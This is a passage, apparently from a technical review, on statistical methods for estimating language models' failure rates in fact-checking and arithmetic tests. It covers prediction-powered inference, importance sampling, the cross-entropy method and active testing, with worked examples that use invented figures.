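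SEA's 25 questions per paragraph reduce the noise but don't remove it. With 25 independent questions, a paragraph with a true error rate of 40% would have about a 15% chance of crossing the 50% threshold. If the questions instead covered five facts in five wordings each, and the model answered every wording of a fact the same way, the chance would be about 32%. Some of SEA's source errors are therefore paragraphs that crossed the threshold by chance, and the count would probably fall if Song and colleagues retested them with new questions.

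### Correcting many grades with a few human ones

People can't grade every answer in a large test, but they can grade a random sample, and the difference between their grades and the judge's can correct the rest. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's failure rate on all answers + (human failure rate − judge's failure rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge marks 35% of 10,000 answers as failures. People grade a random sample of 400 of the 10,000 and find 120 failures (30%), while the judge marked 136 of the same 400 as failures (34%). The judge's rate on the sample was 4 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the overall failure rate is 35 − 4 = 31%.

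Using the judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose its 136 marks include 114 of the 120 true failures and 22 false alarms, so it disagrees with people on only 28 answers. The standard error of the estimate is then about 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the 400 human grades alone. A standard error of 1.4 points without the judge would require about 1,100 human grades.

The saving largely disappears when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 2.5% and a judge that is 90% accurate in both directions, false alarms outnumber true failures, and the formula above has almost twice the standard error of human grades alone. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ chosen to reduce the error:

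estimate = human failure rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the 2.5% case the best value is about 0.19, and the standard error is only about 8% smaller than with human grades alone. Fiedler shows that λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the method degrades gradually, whereas the sensitivity and specificity correction becomes very unstable. Even so, in the biology comparison with Mistral Large as the judge, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true lead of 4.8.

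Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction is more precise than having people grade a random sample. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, a large calibration set and unlimited automatic grading, it is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. Mistral-7B's corrected rate of 56% is well inside this range, but GPT-4o's 2.5% is far outside it. None of the seven judges tested on human votes between chatbot answers was accurate enough for the correction to be more precise, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Automatic grades therefore save less human work on strong models, whose failures are hardest to find, than on models that fail often.

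Prediction-powered inference also needs the human sample to come from the same answers that the judge graded. In an adaptive test, that means sampling from every round, since the later claims may be harder to grade than the seeds. A sample of only the answers the judge marked as failures would show how many of those failures are genuine, but not how many others the judge missed. The human graders must look up the facts themselves, because if they rely on GPT-4o's reference answers they will repeat its mistakes.

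Fiedler lists adaptive data collection among the settings that the analysis doesn't address, so its results for PPI++ don't automatically apply here. The safest plan is to finish the search, freeze the full set of answers and only then draw the human sample. This estimates the true failure rate on the claims in the test. Estimating μ also requires weighting those claims to match p.

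## Importance weights and the variance of an estimate

Adaptive tests skew their samples on purpose, and importance weights correct for the skew. How precise the corrected figure is depends on the proposal distribution q, from which the claims actually come. Here is a simpler newsroom than the earlier one, with only two kinds of claim. (The figures are again invented.)

| Kind of claim | Share of claims, p | Failure probability, r | p × r |
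| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

The failure rate μ is 0.039. If the tester samples plainly from p, each draw has a variance of μ(1−μ) = 0.0375.

### Correcting a skewed sample

Suppose the tester draws 250 claims from each group. The model fails on about 5 of the ordinary claims and about 100 of the hard ones. The raw failure rate is then about 21%, more than five times μ.

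The importance weight w = p/q is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for an ordinary claim and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for a hard one. Counting each failure by its weight gives

(5 × 1.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 500 = 0.039.

In general, the estimate is the average of F × w over the n claims in the test. Write E_q for an average over claims that come from q, and E_p for one over claims that come from p. Then

E_q[F·w] = Σ q(x) r(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) r(x) = E_p[F] = μ.

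The q(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased (right on average) for almost any proposal. *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, a RAND paper by Kahn and Marshall (1953), presents this technique as one of three ways to get the same accuracy from fewer samples.

The cancellation works only where q(x) is above zero, so q must cover every claim in p on which the model can fail. If the tester draws only hard claims, each has a weight of 0.05, and the estimate averages 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. Drawing more hard claims does not recover the other 0.019. Leaving out claims can only remove failures, so any error from a gap in q makes the model look better than it is.

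The proposal can safely leave out claims that the model never fails on, but a tester rarely knows which ones those are. In his *Monte Carlo* lectures, Owen (2018) therefore recommends a proposal that can generate every claim that p can.

### How much the estimate varies

F is either 0 or 1, so F² = F, and the average of (F·w)² is Σ p(x)² r(x)/q(x). Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance per draw:

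σ² = Σ p(x)² r(x)/q(x) − μ².

The standard error of the estimate is √(σ²/n). For the test with half its claims from each group,

σ² = 0.95² × 0.02/0.5 + 0.05² × 0.40/0.5 − 0.039² = 0.0366.

The next table compares four ways of splitting the draws. The third column gives the number of claims needed for a standard error of a tenth of μ.

| Ordinary / hard (%) | Variance per draw | Claims needed | Failures found in 500 claims |
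| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 / 5 (plain sampling) | 0.0375 | 2,460 | 20 |
| 81 / 19 | 0.0260 | 1,710 | 46 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.0366 | 2,400 | 105 |
| 5 / 95 | 0.361 | 23,700 | 190 |

The even split finds five times as many failures as plain sampling and estimates μ slightly better, so it's a good choice for a tester with both aims. In the last row, the search for failures goes too far. The raw failure rate is 38%, but the weighted estimate has nearly ten times the variance of the estimate from plain sampling.

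The test in the last row can be misleading because only about 25 of its 500 claims are ordinary, and these produce half a failure on average. About 61% of such tests contain no ordinary failure, and the estimate comes out near 0.020. A single ordinary failure has a weight of 19 and raises the estimate to about 0.058. The estimates average 0.039 over many tests, but hardly any single test gives a figure close to that.

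The tester has to calculate the standard error from the spread of the F·w values. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, point out that the usual binomial intervals no longer apply once the outcomes have weights. In the 61% of tests with no ordinary failure, the calculated standard error is only about 0.001, so the tester would report a failure rate of 2.0%, give or take 0.1 percentage points, when the true rate is 3.9%.

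### The best proposal for repeatable failures

Suppose the model always does the same thing with the same claim, so that every r(x) is either 0 or 1. The best proposal then draws only failing claims, in proportion to p:

q(x) = p(x)/μ if the model fails on x, and 0 otherwise.

Every draw is a failure with weight p(x)/q(x) = μ, so F·w always equals μ. The estimate therefore has zero variance, and one claim would be enough to determine μ.

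Nobody can use this proposal, because drawing from it requires knowing every claim the model fails on, and calculating the weights requires knowing μ. Cao and Choe (2018) explain in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* that the same problem arises with engineering simulators, where the only way to learn whether an input fails is to run it.

An approximation to the ideal can still greatly reduce the variance. Owen estimates how often a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. This happened twice in 10,000 plain simulations. Making the four tasks that determine the finishing date four times longer on average, then weighting the results, cut the variance by a factor of about 1,200. But Owen had two advantages that a tester of fact-checking models usually lacks. The task lengths completely determine the finishing date, and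 Owen knew which tasks mattered.

### The best proposal for random failures

When the model fails on claim x with probability r(x), the tester needs the q that minimises Σ p²r/q, subject to the q(x) adding up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one claim to another must leave the sum unchanged. The derivative of each term, −p²r/q², must therefore be the same for every claim, which makes q² proportional to p²r, so

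q(x) ∝ p(x)√r(x).

Chen and Choe (2017) prove a more general version of this result in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*. The smallest possible variance per draw is (Σ p√r)² − μ².

For the newsroom, p√r is 0.95 × √0.02 = 0.1344 for ordinary claims and 0.05 × √0.40 = 0.0316 for hard ones. These values give the 81/19 split in the table, and the variance is 0.1660² − 0.039² = 0.0260. This split needs 31% fewer claims than plain sampling, which is a useful reduction but far smaller than a factor of 1,200.

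It's tempting to draw claims in proportion to p·r instead, so that each kind of claim appears as often as it does among the failures. Setting q = p·r/μ gives

Σ p²r/q = μ Σ p = μ,

provided every r(x) is above zero. The variance is then μ − μ², exactly the same as for plain sampling. In the example, this proposal draws 49% ordinary claims and 51% hard ones, and all that effort gains nothing in precision.

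If the model can fail on only a share s of the claims in p, sampling in proportion to p·r gives a variance of μ(s − μ). If failures are repeatable, s equals μ and the variance is zero, so the two results agree. This sampling reduces the variance only by avoiding claims on which the model never fails.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to language models that solve arithmetic word problems. They describe p·r as the proposal with the least variance, which is correct only for repeatable failures. However, they ask each question K times and count a failure when the majority vote is wrong, which makes failures more repeatable as K grows. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one type of problem, importance sampling reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 1.06 with K = 4, 2.75 with K = 8 and 156 with K = 16.

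Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective without voting. A reader who asks a chatbot about a rumour once gets one answer, without a vote, and the failure rate of a vote among 16 answers isn't μ. Kim and colleagues also count one "inference" per question whatever K is, so a test with K = 16 needs 16 times as many answers as they count.

The tester can reduce the variance without knowing r precisely. In the newsroom, any split with between 49% and 95% ordinary claims has a lower variance than plain sampling. Below 49%, the variance rises quickly. At 20%, it is 0.090, about 2.4 times that of plain sampling.

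### Asking about the same claim again

A failure probability of 0.40 could mean that the model fails on each hard claim 40% of the time, or that it always fails on 40% of them and never on the rest. If the tester asks about each claim once and can choose only between the two groups, the variance is the same in both cases. The square-root rule therefore still applies to repeatable failures when the tester doesn't know which claims in a group will fail.

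The difference matters if the tester asks more than once. If the failures on a claim really are random and independent, N tries at each claim will average out some of the chance, and the best proposal is

q ∝ p√(r² + r(1−r)/N).

This equals p√r when N = 1 and approaches p·r as N grows. Cao and Choe give a related formula in which the number of tries also varies by input.

With ten tries at each claim, the best split is 68/32, and about 200 claims are as informative as 1,710 claims tried once. At the 66 cents per labelled claim in *VERITAS*, that would cut the cost of the claims from about $1,130 to $132, although someone still has to grade 2,000 answers. But if the model always fails on the same 40% of hard claims, the extra tries add no information.

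### Fixing the number from each group

When claims come at random from q, chance decides how many of them are ordinary. Stratified sampling removes this source of error by fixing the number from each group in advance. The estimate is

0.95 × (failure rate on ordinary claims) + 0.05 × (failure rate on hard claims).

Its variance, multiplied by n to make it comparable with the earlier figures, is Σ p²r(1−r)/q, where q is now the share of the test given to each group. The variance is lowest when q is proportional to p√(r(1−r)), which is 0.133 for ordinary claims and 0.0245 for hard ones. This splits the test about 84/16 and gives a scaled variance of (0.133 + 0.0245)² = 0.0248.

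A test of 500 claims would then have 422 ordinary claims and 78 hard ones. It would produce about 40 failures, twice as many as plain sampling, and give a better estimate of μ.

Fixing the number drawn from each group lowers the variance from 0.0375 to 0.0306, even with the natural 95/5 split. This is more than half of the available gain, and it requires no knowledge of r. Plain random sampling is hard to justify when the groups and their shares are known.

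By contrast, fixing the number of claims from each group makes almost no difference when the split is even. The expected F·w is then 0.038 for an ordinary claim and 0.040 for a hard one, so drawing a few more claims than planned from one group barely changes the estimate.

### Keeping some draws from the target

The test with 95% hard claims went wrong because its ordinary claims had a weight of 19. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, prevents such weights by combining the tester's preferred proposal, q₀, with the target distribution:

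q = λp + (1−λ)q₀.

Because q is at least λp, the weight p/q is at most 1/λ. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The following example uses the mixture with the 5/95 split as q₀.

| Share from p, λ | Ordinary / hard (%) | Largest weight | Variance per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 / 95 | 19 | 0.361 |
| 0.1 | 14 / 86 | 6.8 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 1.9 | 0.0366 |

With λ = 0.5, the mixture turns the worst test in the earlier table into the even split. The bound on the weights also limits the variance, which can't exceed μ/λ − μ² however badly the tester chose q₀. For λ = 0.5 this limit is 0.0765, about twice the variance of plain sampling.

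The mixture also draws claims that q₀ leaves out. If q₀ contains only hard claims and λ is 0.1, then 9.5% of the draws are ordinary claims. The variance is high, at 0.190, but the estimate is now right on average instead of staying near 0.02.

A defensive mixture limits the damage from a bad q₀ but doesn't make q₀ good. In this example the best λ is about 0.84, far above Hesterberg's usual range, because ordinary claims cause nearly half of the failures. If q₀ is excellent, diluting it makes the estimate worse. Owen warns that the guarantee is relative to plain sampling, not to q₀ alone.

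A mixture can also have a separate component for each known kind of failure. Hesterberg used one for an electricity company that wanted to know how likely it was to run out of oil in winter. Combining the ordinary distribution with a single proposal aimed at shortages was 26 times as efficient as plain sampling for estimating the average cost of shortages. With seven components, one for each combination of months that could cause a shortage, it was 212 times as efficient. A tester could have one component for misleading headlines and another for statistics, but this would not help with kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

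The same simulation also had to estimate quantities unrelated to shortages. If the mixture had not included the ordinary distribution, the usual weighted estimate of these quantities would have done 3,000 times worse than plain sampling. A test that has to supply several figures, such as the rate of wrong verdicts and the rate of poor justifications, therefore calls for caution, because a proposal that suits one figure may be terrible for another.

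### Dividing by the total weight

Sometimes the tester knows p and q only up to a constant, for example that one claim is twice as likely as another but not how likely either is. Self-normalised weights get round this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n:

estimate = Σ wF / Σ w.

Any unknown constant appears in both sums and cancels. The resulting estimate has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the 81/19 split and 500 claims, the estimate is too high by about 0.00003 on average, and its standard error is about 0.007. Even with 95% hard claims, the bias is only about 0.0007, against a standard error of 0.027. The variance per draw with the 81/19 split rises slightly, from 0.0260 to 0.0271.

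A more serious drawback is that q must now cover every claim in p, including those on which the model never fails. If the tester draws only hard claims, they all have the same weight, so the weights cancel and the estimate is the raw failure rate of 0.40. This is ten times the true value, whereas the ordinary weighted estimate of 0.02 was about half the true value.

Self-normalised weights also can't reach zero variance, even when failures are repeatable. Owen notes that with these weights, the best proposal for a rare event draws failing claims only half the time, because the estimate needs passing claims for its denominator. Hesterberg recommends the ordinary estimate for small probabilities when the full weights are available, and a failure rate of a few percent is surely small enough.

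### Using quantities with a known average

A control variate is a quantity that the tester can measure for every claim and whose true average is known. The weight itself is one, because its average under q is Σ p = 1 if q covers all of p. If the average weight in a sample is 0.97, the sample has too few of the claims with large weights, and the tester can adjust for this:

estimate = average of F·w − β × (average of w − 1).

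The best β is the slope from a regression of F·w on w. For the 81/19 split, using it lowers the variance from 0.0260 to 0.0250. Fixing the same split in advance also gives 0.0250, because with two groups the average weight determines how many claims came from each. The reduction is small, as Hesterberg also found for small probabilities.

A quantity that predicts failure would help more. PPI++ applies the same principle, using the judge's grades as the predictor and their average over a large set of answers instead of a known average.

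Control variates can also fix the weakness of the defensive mixture. Owen describes a version with one control variate for each component of the mixture. With the best coefficients, the estimate's variance is no higher than if the tester had used only the draws from p or only the draws from q₀, whichever is better. If q₀ is excellent and λ = 0.1, the tester therefore loses at most the equivalent of a tenth of the sample.

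### What effective sample size misses

A common check on weighted results is the effective sample size:

nₑ = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted claims that would give an equally precise estimate if outcomes had the same variance whatever their weights. For 500 claims, it is about 443 with the 81/19 split, 276 with the even split and 28 with 95% hard claims, so it does identify the worst proposal.

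The effective sample size can also reveal that a sensible-looking proposal is bad. In the software project, Owen first made all ten tasks four times longer, not just the four that determine the finishing date. A sample of 10,000 had an effective size of 4.9, and one simulation had 43% of the total weight.

But the formula uses only the weights, not the failures. It ranks plain sampling, with an effective size of 500, above the 81/19 split, even though the 81/19 split estimates μ more precisely. It also gives the even split an effective size of just over half the number of its claims, although that split is slightly more precise than plain sampling.

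The worst fault of the effective sample size is that it doesn't account for claims that q leaves out. When the tester draws only hard claims, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum, even though the test misses almost half of the failures.

Hesterberg also suggests checking that the average weight is close to 1 and that a few claims don't account for most of the calculated variance. The first check would expose the test with only hard claims, where the average weight is 0.05. However, it measures what share of the claims is missing, not how many of the failures are missing. Suppose q leaves out a kind of claim that makes up 0.5% of p, and the model always fails on it. The average weight would be about 0.995, which could easily differ from 1 by chance, but the estimate would be half a percentage point too low.

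A defensive mixture gives the tester some chance of finding such claims. If 250 of the 500 claims come from p, the probability that those 250 include none of the missing kind is 0.995²⁵⁰, or about 29%.

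## Learning where to sample from observed failures

Those calculations used the failure probabilities r, which a tester doesn't know at the start. The tester has to learn a good q from the failures observed so far. One way is to refit q after each round so that it draws more claims like the ones the model failed on. Another is to train a second model to predict failures and use its predictions to choose which claims to check.

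### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein published the cross-entropy method in 1999, building on his work from 1997. Engineers use it for probabilities too small to estimate by ordinary simulation. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give the example of a telecommunications system that very rarely rejects a call. For fact-checking claims, the method would work like this:

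1. Draw a batch of claims from the current q, which is usually p in the first round.
2. Ask the tested model about each claim and keep the failures.
3. Give each failure its importance weight, p/q.
4. Refit q to the weighted failures.
5. Smooth the result by mixing the new q with the old one.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for several rounds.
7. Draw a fresh sample from the final q and calculate the weighted estimate of μ.

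The method takes its name from step 4. It can't use the ideal proposal for repeatable failures, so it looks for the closest proposal of a simple form, using cross-entropy to measure closeness.

Suppose each claim comes from a template with several fields, and q picks the value of each field independently. For one field, let a_j be the share of all failures that have value j, and v_j the probability that q gives to j. The closest match is the one that maximises

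Σ a_j ln v_j,

subject to the v_j adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one value to another must leave the sum unchanged, so a_j/v_j is the same for every value, which means v_j = a_j. In other words, q should draw each value as often as it appears among the failures. De Boer and colleagues point out that one could instead look for the q with the lowest variance, but this generally takes complicated numerical optimisation, whereas the cross-entropy answer is often a simple proportion.

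### One update by hand

For example, the template "[Country] adopted a new constitution in the [decade]" could be filled with four countries (Chile, Ghana, Nepal and Norway) and four decades (the 1950s to the 1980s). The tester wants the average failure rate over all 16 combinations, so p is 1/16, or 0.0625, for each.

After one round, q draws Nepal with probability 0.4 and each other country with probability 0.2. It also draws the 1950s with probability 0.4 and each other decade with probability 0.2. The tester draws 100 claims from this q, and the model fails on 13 of them. (The figures are invented.)

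| Claim | q | Weight, p/q | Failures | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nepal, 1950s | 0.16 | 0.39 | 8 | 3.13 |
| Nepal, 1960s | 0.08 | 0.78 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Ghana, 1950s | 0.08 | 0.78 | 2 | 1.56 |
| Chile, 1970s | 0.04 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Total | | | 13 | 7.81 |

Nepal appears in 10 of the 13 failures, or 77%, but that is partly because so many of the test questions were about Nepal. The weights correct for this. Nepal has 4.69 of the total weight of 7.81, so its refitted probability is 0.6, compared with 0.2 each for Ghana and Chile and 0 for Norway.

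Without smoothing, Norway's probability would be 0, so no later round would include a claim about Norway and the test could never discover a failure there. Averaging the old and new values gives Norway 0.1 and Nepal 0.5, and leaves the other two countries at 0.2 each. The same calculation gives the 1950s a probability of 0.5, so the next round will draw the claim about Nepal in the 1950s with probability 0.25, up from 0.16.

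### Patterns that independent fields miss

A proposal that picks each field separately can't represent every pattern of failure. Suppose the model always fails on Nepal in the 1950s and on Ghana in the 1970s, and never on anything else. The refitted q picks Nepal or Ghana with equal probability, then the 1950s or the 1970s with equal probability. Half of its draws are combinations on which the model never fails, such as Nepal in the 1970s. Even so, the estimate needs only a seventh as many claims as plain sampling.

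In a worse case, the model fails on each of the four countries in a different decade. All failures then fall on four of the 16 combinations, but every country and every decade accounts for exactly a quarter of them. The refitted q is the same as p, so the method has learned nothing, even though the failures follow a regular pattern.

A mixture of several proposals can represent such patterns, for example with one component for Nepal in the 1950s and another for Ghana in the 1970s. Engineers have developed several versions of this approach, and *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) cites some of them. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) warn that a method with a single proposal can settle on one kind of failure and miss others that matter. Their method updates several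 proposals at once and reuses draws from earlier rounds.

Having many fields also causes trouble. In *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn tried the method on a problem with 80 yes-or-no variables and a true probability of about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. A typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a calculated relative error of 0.3, so the true value was more than five standard errors away. The learning rounds used 10,000 draws each, and Kroese and colleagues say larger rounds would help considerably.

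### When there are too few failures to learn from

Step 4 can't be done if a round contains no failures. De Boer and colleagues avoid this by starting with an easier target. In their example, they estimate how often the shortest route through a network of five links with random lengths is longer than 2, which happens about once in 75,000 simulations. In each round they refit the proposal to the tenth of simulations in which the shortest route is longest, even if none of those routes is longer than 2, so the cutoff rises from 0.575 in the first round to 2 in the fifth.

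The five rounds used 1,000 draws each, and the final estimate used another 100,000 and had a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws for the same precision, about 950 times as many.

A right-or-wrong verdict has no such scale, but FACT-AUDIT's grades from 1 to 10 could provide one. In each round, a tester could refit q to the worst-graded tenth of the answers, until the cutoff for that tenth falls to a grade of 3. This would help only if mediocre answers tend to come from the same kinds of claim as outright failures, which nobody seems to have checked.

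### Rare failures in arithmetic

Kim and colleagues say they are the first to apply the cross-entropy method to evaluating language models. Their *Five-Nines* study uses nine templates for school arithmetic problems, with fields for names and numbers. One template describes how many balls a juggler has, what fraction of them are golf balls, and what fraction of the golf balls are blue. Each template yields about 100,000 problems, all equally likely under p, and a formula gives the correct answers.

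Kim and colleagues chose three small models to keep the cost down. They first ran the models on all the problems, and found that a single value in one field often accounted for most of a model's failures on a template:

- gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had 82% of its failures on the juggling problem when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one example it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
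- Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 86% of its failures on a problem about mixing sugar and water when the ratio contained 1 for the water. It converted cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 81% of its failures on a problem about harvesting fruit when the field had an area of 35.

They then ran ten learning rounds, starting from p, with 500 to 100,000 problems per round. They smoothed very cautiously, taking only 10% of each new q from the latest failures. Even if every round gave the same refit, the final q would be about 35% uniform in each field, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. De Boer and colleagues recommend taking 40% to 90% from the new values, although their advice is for the version of the method that searches for a best solution.

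A question counts as a failure if the majority vote among K answers is wrong or tied. The next table shows the failure rate and the gain for three combinations of model and problem, with a tenth of the final draws coming from p. The gain is the number of questions plain sampling needs to reach a given interval width, divided by the number needed with the learned q.

| Model and problem | Failure rate, K = 4 (%) | K = 8 | K = 16 | Gain, K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
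| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, length of fish | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.061 | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.870 | 0.127 | 0.095 | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 5.54 | 3.37 | 2.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Gains tend to rise with K because voting makes failures more repeatable. Suppose a model gets one question wrong on 10% of tries and another wrong on 70%, and its wrong answers to each question always agree. With four votes, it fails the first question 5.2% of the time and the second 92% of the time. With 16 votes, those rates become 0.006% and 97%. Voting therefore removes most of the chance failures and leaves the ones that depend on the question, which are the ones q can learn to target.

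The gain of 156 is an outlier. Kim and colleagues report gains for 17 combinations at K = 16 with this mixture, and the second-highest is 17 and the median 4.4. On the popcorn problem, the failures were spread over many values, and the learned q was no better than plain sampling.

The published figures also suggest that the method achieved a gain of 156 on the fruit problem because nearly all the failures involved the same multiplication. For K = 16, the paper's measure of how unevenly failures are spread is at its maximum for both the area of the field (nine values) and the fruit per unit of area (60 values). Practically every failure must therefore have had the same pair of numbers, apparently 35 and 43, whose multiplication the paper gives as an example of Gemini's errors. This pair appears in one problem out of 540, and the overall failure rate is 0.095%, so the model fails on about half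 of the problems that contain it.

### How far to trust the savings

Kim and colleagues calculated the savings by simulation. For each problem they stored 16 answers from Qwen, 32 from Gemini and 40 from gpt-oss, then drew votes from these answers instead of querying the models again. This is sensible, but it misses some rare errors. If Qwen gets a problem wrong on 5% of tries, there is a 44% chance that all 16 of its stored answers are right, and then the simulation can never show it failing that problem. This probably makes failures look somewhat more repeatable than they are.

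The researchers also had information that an ordinary tester lacks. They report gains for the combinations of round size and final sample size that turned out best, including only those whose 99% intervals contained the true failure rate in 98% to 100% of repeated trials. An ordinary tester has to choose the round size in advance and can't check the intervals this way without knowing the true rate.

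A smaller problem is that their algorithm ends with a fresh sample, but they count draws as if those from the learning rounds were also used in the final estimate. If the tester discards those draws, the number needed could be up to twice as high, which would reduce the gain from 156 to as little as 78. A tester who keeps them must weight each one using the q that produced it, not the final q.

The main results omit nine of the 27 combinations of model and template because the models had no failures on them, even after about 100,000 problems. Plain sampling is least adequate in these cases, and the method also has no failures to learn from. Combinations with some failures can be difficult too. With K = 16, gpt-oss fails on 0.0254% of the fish problems, so a first round of 500 has an 88% chance of containing no failures, which would leave q unchanged. There is about a 28% chance that all ten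 rounds contain no failures.

The title refers to a reliability of 99.999%, or a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate the study estimated from observed failures was 0.017%, 17 times higher. The study still separated models that a normal benchmark would treat as equally good. On the fish problem with K = 16, gpt-oss failed 0.0254% of the time, Gemini 0.0328% and Qwen 0.0614%.

### What factual claims would need

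The study tests arithmetic, which is convenient because a formula gives the right answer to any problem. A version for fact-checking would need a correct verdict for every combination of fields. A database such as Wikidata could supply verdicts for the constitution template if its records were complete, but a missing record doesn't mean a country kept its old constitution. The tester would also need a realistic p, because readers don't ask about every country and decade equally often. A uniform average over the template would not be the failure rate they experience.

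It's also doubtful that factual failures are concentrated enough for q to learn from them. A problem with multiplying 35 by 43 affects every question that contains these numbers, whatever the fruit or the farmer's name. In the constitution template, each combination of country and decade is a separate fact. The model may know about Nepal in the 1950s but not in the 1960s, so q can learn something useful only if the model is generally weak on Nepal or on a particular decade. The studies of knowledge graphs found that errors do cluster, but far less than in the fruit problem.

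The tester could use broader fields, such as the topic, the number of reasoning steps and whether the claim comes with evidence. These fit more kinds of claim, but each combination covers many different facts, and the model checks some of them correctly. The failure probabilities would therefore not be close to 0 or 1, and the savings would be modest, as in the two-group newsroom. The *Five-Nines* results at K = 4, with gains mostly between 1 and 4, are a better guide to the likely savings than the results at K = 16.

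### Predicting failures before checking claims

Kim and colleagues reduce the number of answers they need from the tested model, because they get the correct verdicts for free. In fact-checking, correct verdicts are the main expense. A newsroom could collect 10,000 claims from its inbox and get the model's verdict on all of them for little money, but be able to afford to have people check only a few hundred. Active testing is a way to choose which claims people should check.

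In *Active Risk Estimation*, Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) derived the proposal distribution that gives the most accurate estimate of a model's error from a limited number of labels. They also derived confidence intervals and studied when this method beats a random sample of the same size. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that researchers in this area usually assume labelling is the main cost and ignore the others, which is reasonable when people have to investigate the claims.

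Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct answers. For true-or-false claims, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The surrogate estimates the probability that each unchecked claim is true.
2. From this, the tester calculates the chance that the tested model's verdict is wrong. If the model accepted a claim that the surrogate considers 30% likely to be true, the chance is 70%.
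3. The tester draws a claim at random, favouring those with a higher chance of a wrong verdict.
4. A person finds the correct verdict, and the tester records whether the model failed.
5. The tester retrains the surrogate with the new verdict and returns to step 1.

Choosing claims like this makes the model look worse than it is, so each result needs a weight. The usual p/q would do if the tester could draw the same claim twice, but there's no point in paying for the same verdict again. Kossen and colleagues therefore use a weight that allows for drawing without replacement. If the pool has N claims and the tester will check M of them, the weight of the m-th claim is

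v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the tester drew that claim from those remaining. The estimate is the average of F × v.

With a pool of 1,000 claims and a budget of 100, a first claim drawn with q = 0.004, four times the uniform probability, has a weight of 0.32, and one drawn with half the uniform probability has a weight of 1.90. If the budget covers the whole pool (M = N), every weight is 1 and the estimate is the pool's failure rate. The estimate is unbiased for the pool however good or bad the surrogate is, provided that every remaining claim has some chance of being drawn. A surrogate that is completely certain about a claim would break this condition, so it's worth mixing in some uniform draws. If the pool is itself a random sample of the newsroom's claims, the estimate is also unbiased for μ.

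### How good the surrogate has to be

A poor surrogate doesn't bias the estimate, but it may not save any labels. Suppose the model fails on 400 of 10,000 claims, and the surrogate flags 1,000 claims as risky. If the flagged claims contain half of the failures, the best split takes 25% of the draws from them and saves about 21% of the labels compared with plain sampling. If the flagged claims contain 90% of the failures, an even split saves about 67%.

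These figures are for sampling in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure probability. Kossen and colleagues instead recommend sampling in proportion to the expected loss, which for right-or-wrong verdicts is the failure probability itself. That works well if the surrogate predicts almost with certainty which claims the model will fail on, but in the two cases above it saves practically nothing, for the reason given in the previous section. The square root is therefore the better choice for right-or-wrong verdicts.

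The surrogate also shouldn't share the tested model's mistakes. Using the tested model's own uncertainty is simplest, but the surrogate's predictions then always match the model's verdicts, and confident errors look safe. Kossen and colleagues advise against this unless computing power is very limited. They suggest using an ensemble or a different kind of model, and found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, can help evaluate neural networks. For a fact-checker, the equivalent would be a surrogate from another model family, preferably with access to search. Their experiments mostly covered image classification and simple numerical prediction, so the results don't show how well a surrogate would predict a language model's factual errors.

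The best evidence on that question is discouraging. The small model that Song and colleagues trained to predict GPT-4o's failures was right only about two-thirds of the time, though on a hard set of paragraphs. *Five-Nines* cites several recent methods that evaluate language models with fewer questions, for example by using historical results or matching the questions' difficulty to the model. Kim and colleagues distinguish their work from these methods because the methods measure general ability on benchmarks where models still fail fairly often.

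Many fact-checking studies report F1, which isn't an average over claims, so a proposal that is good for estimating the failure rate may be inefficient for F1. In *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010) derive an optimal proposal for F-measures.

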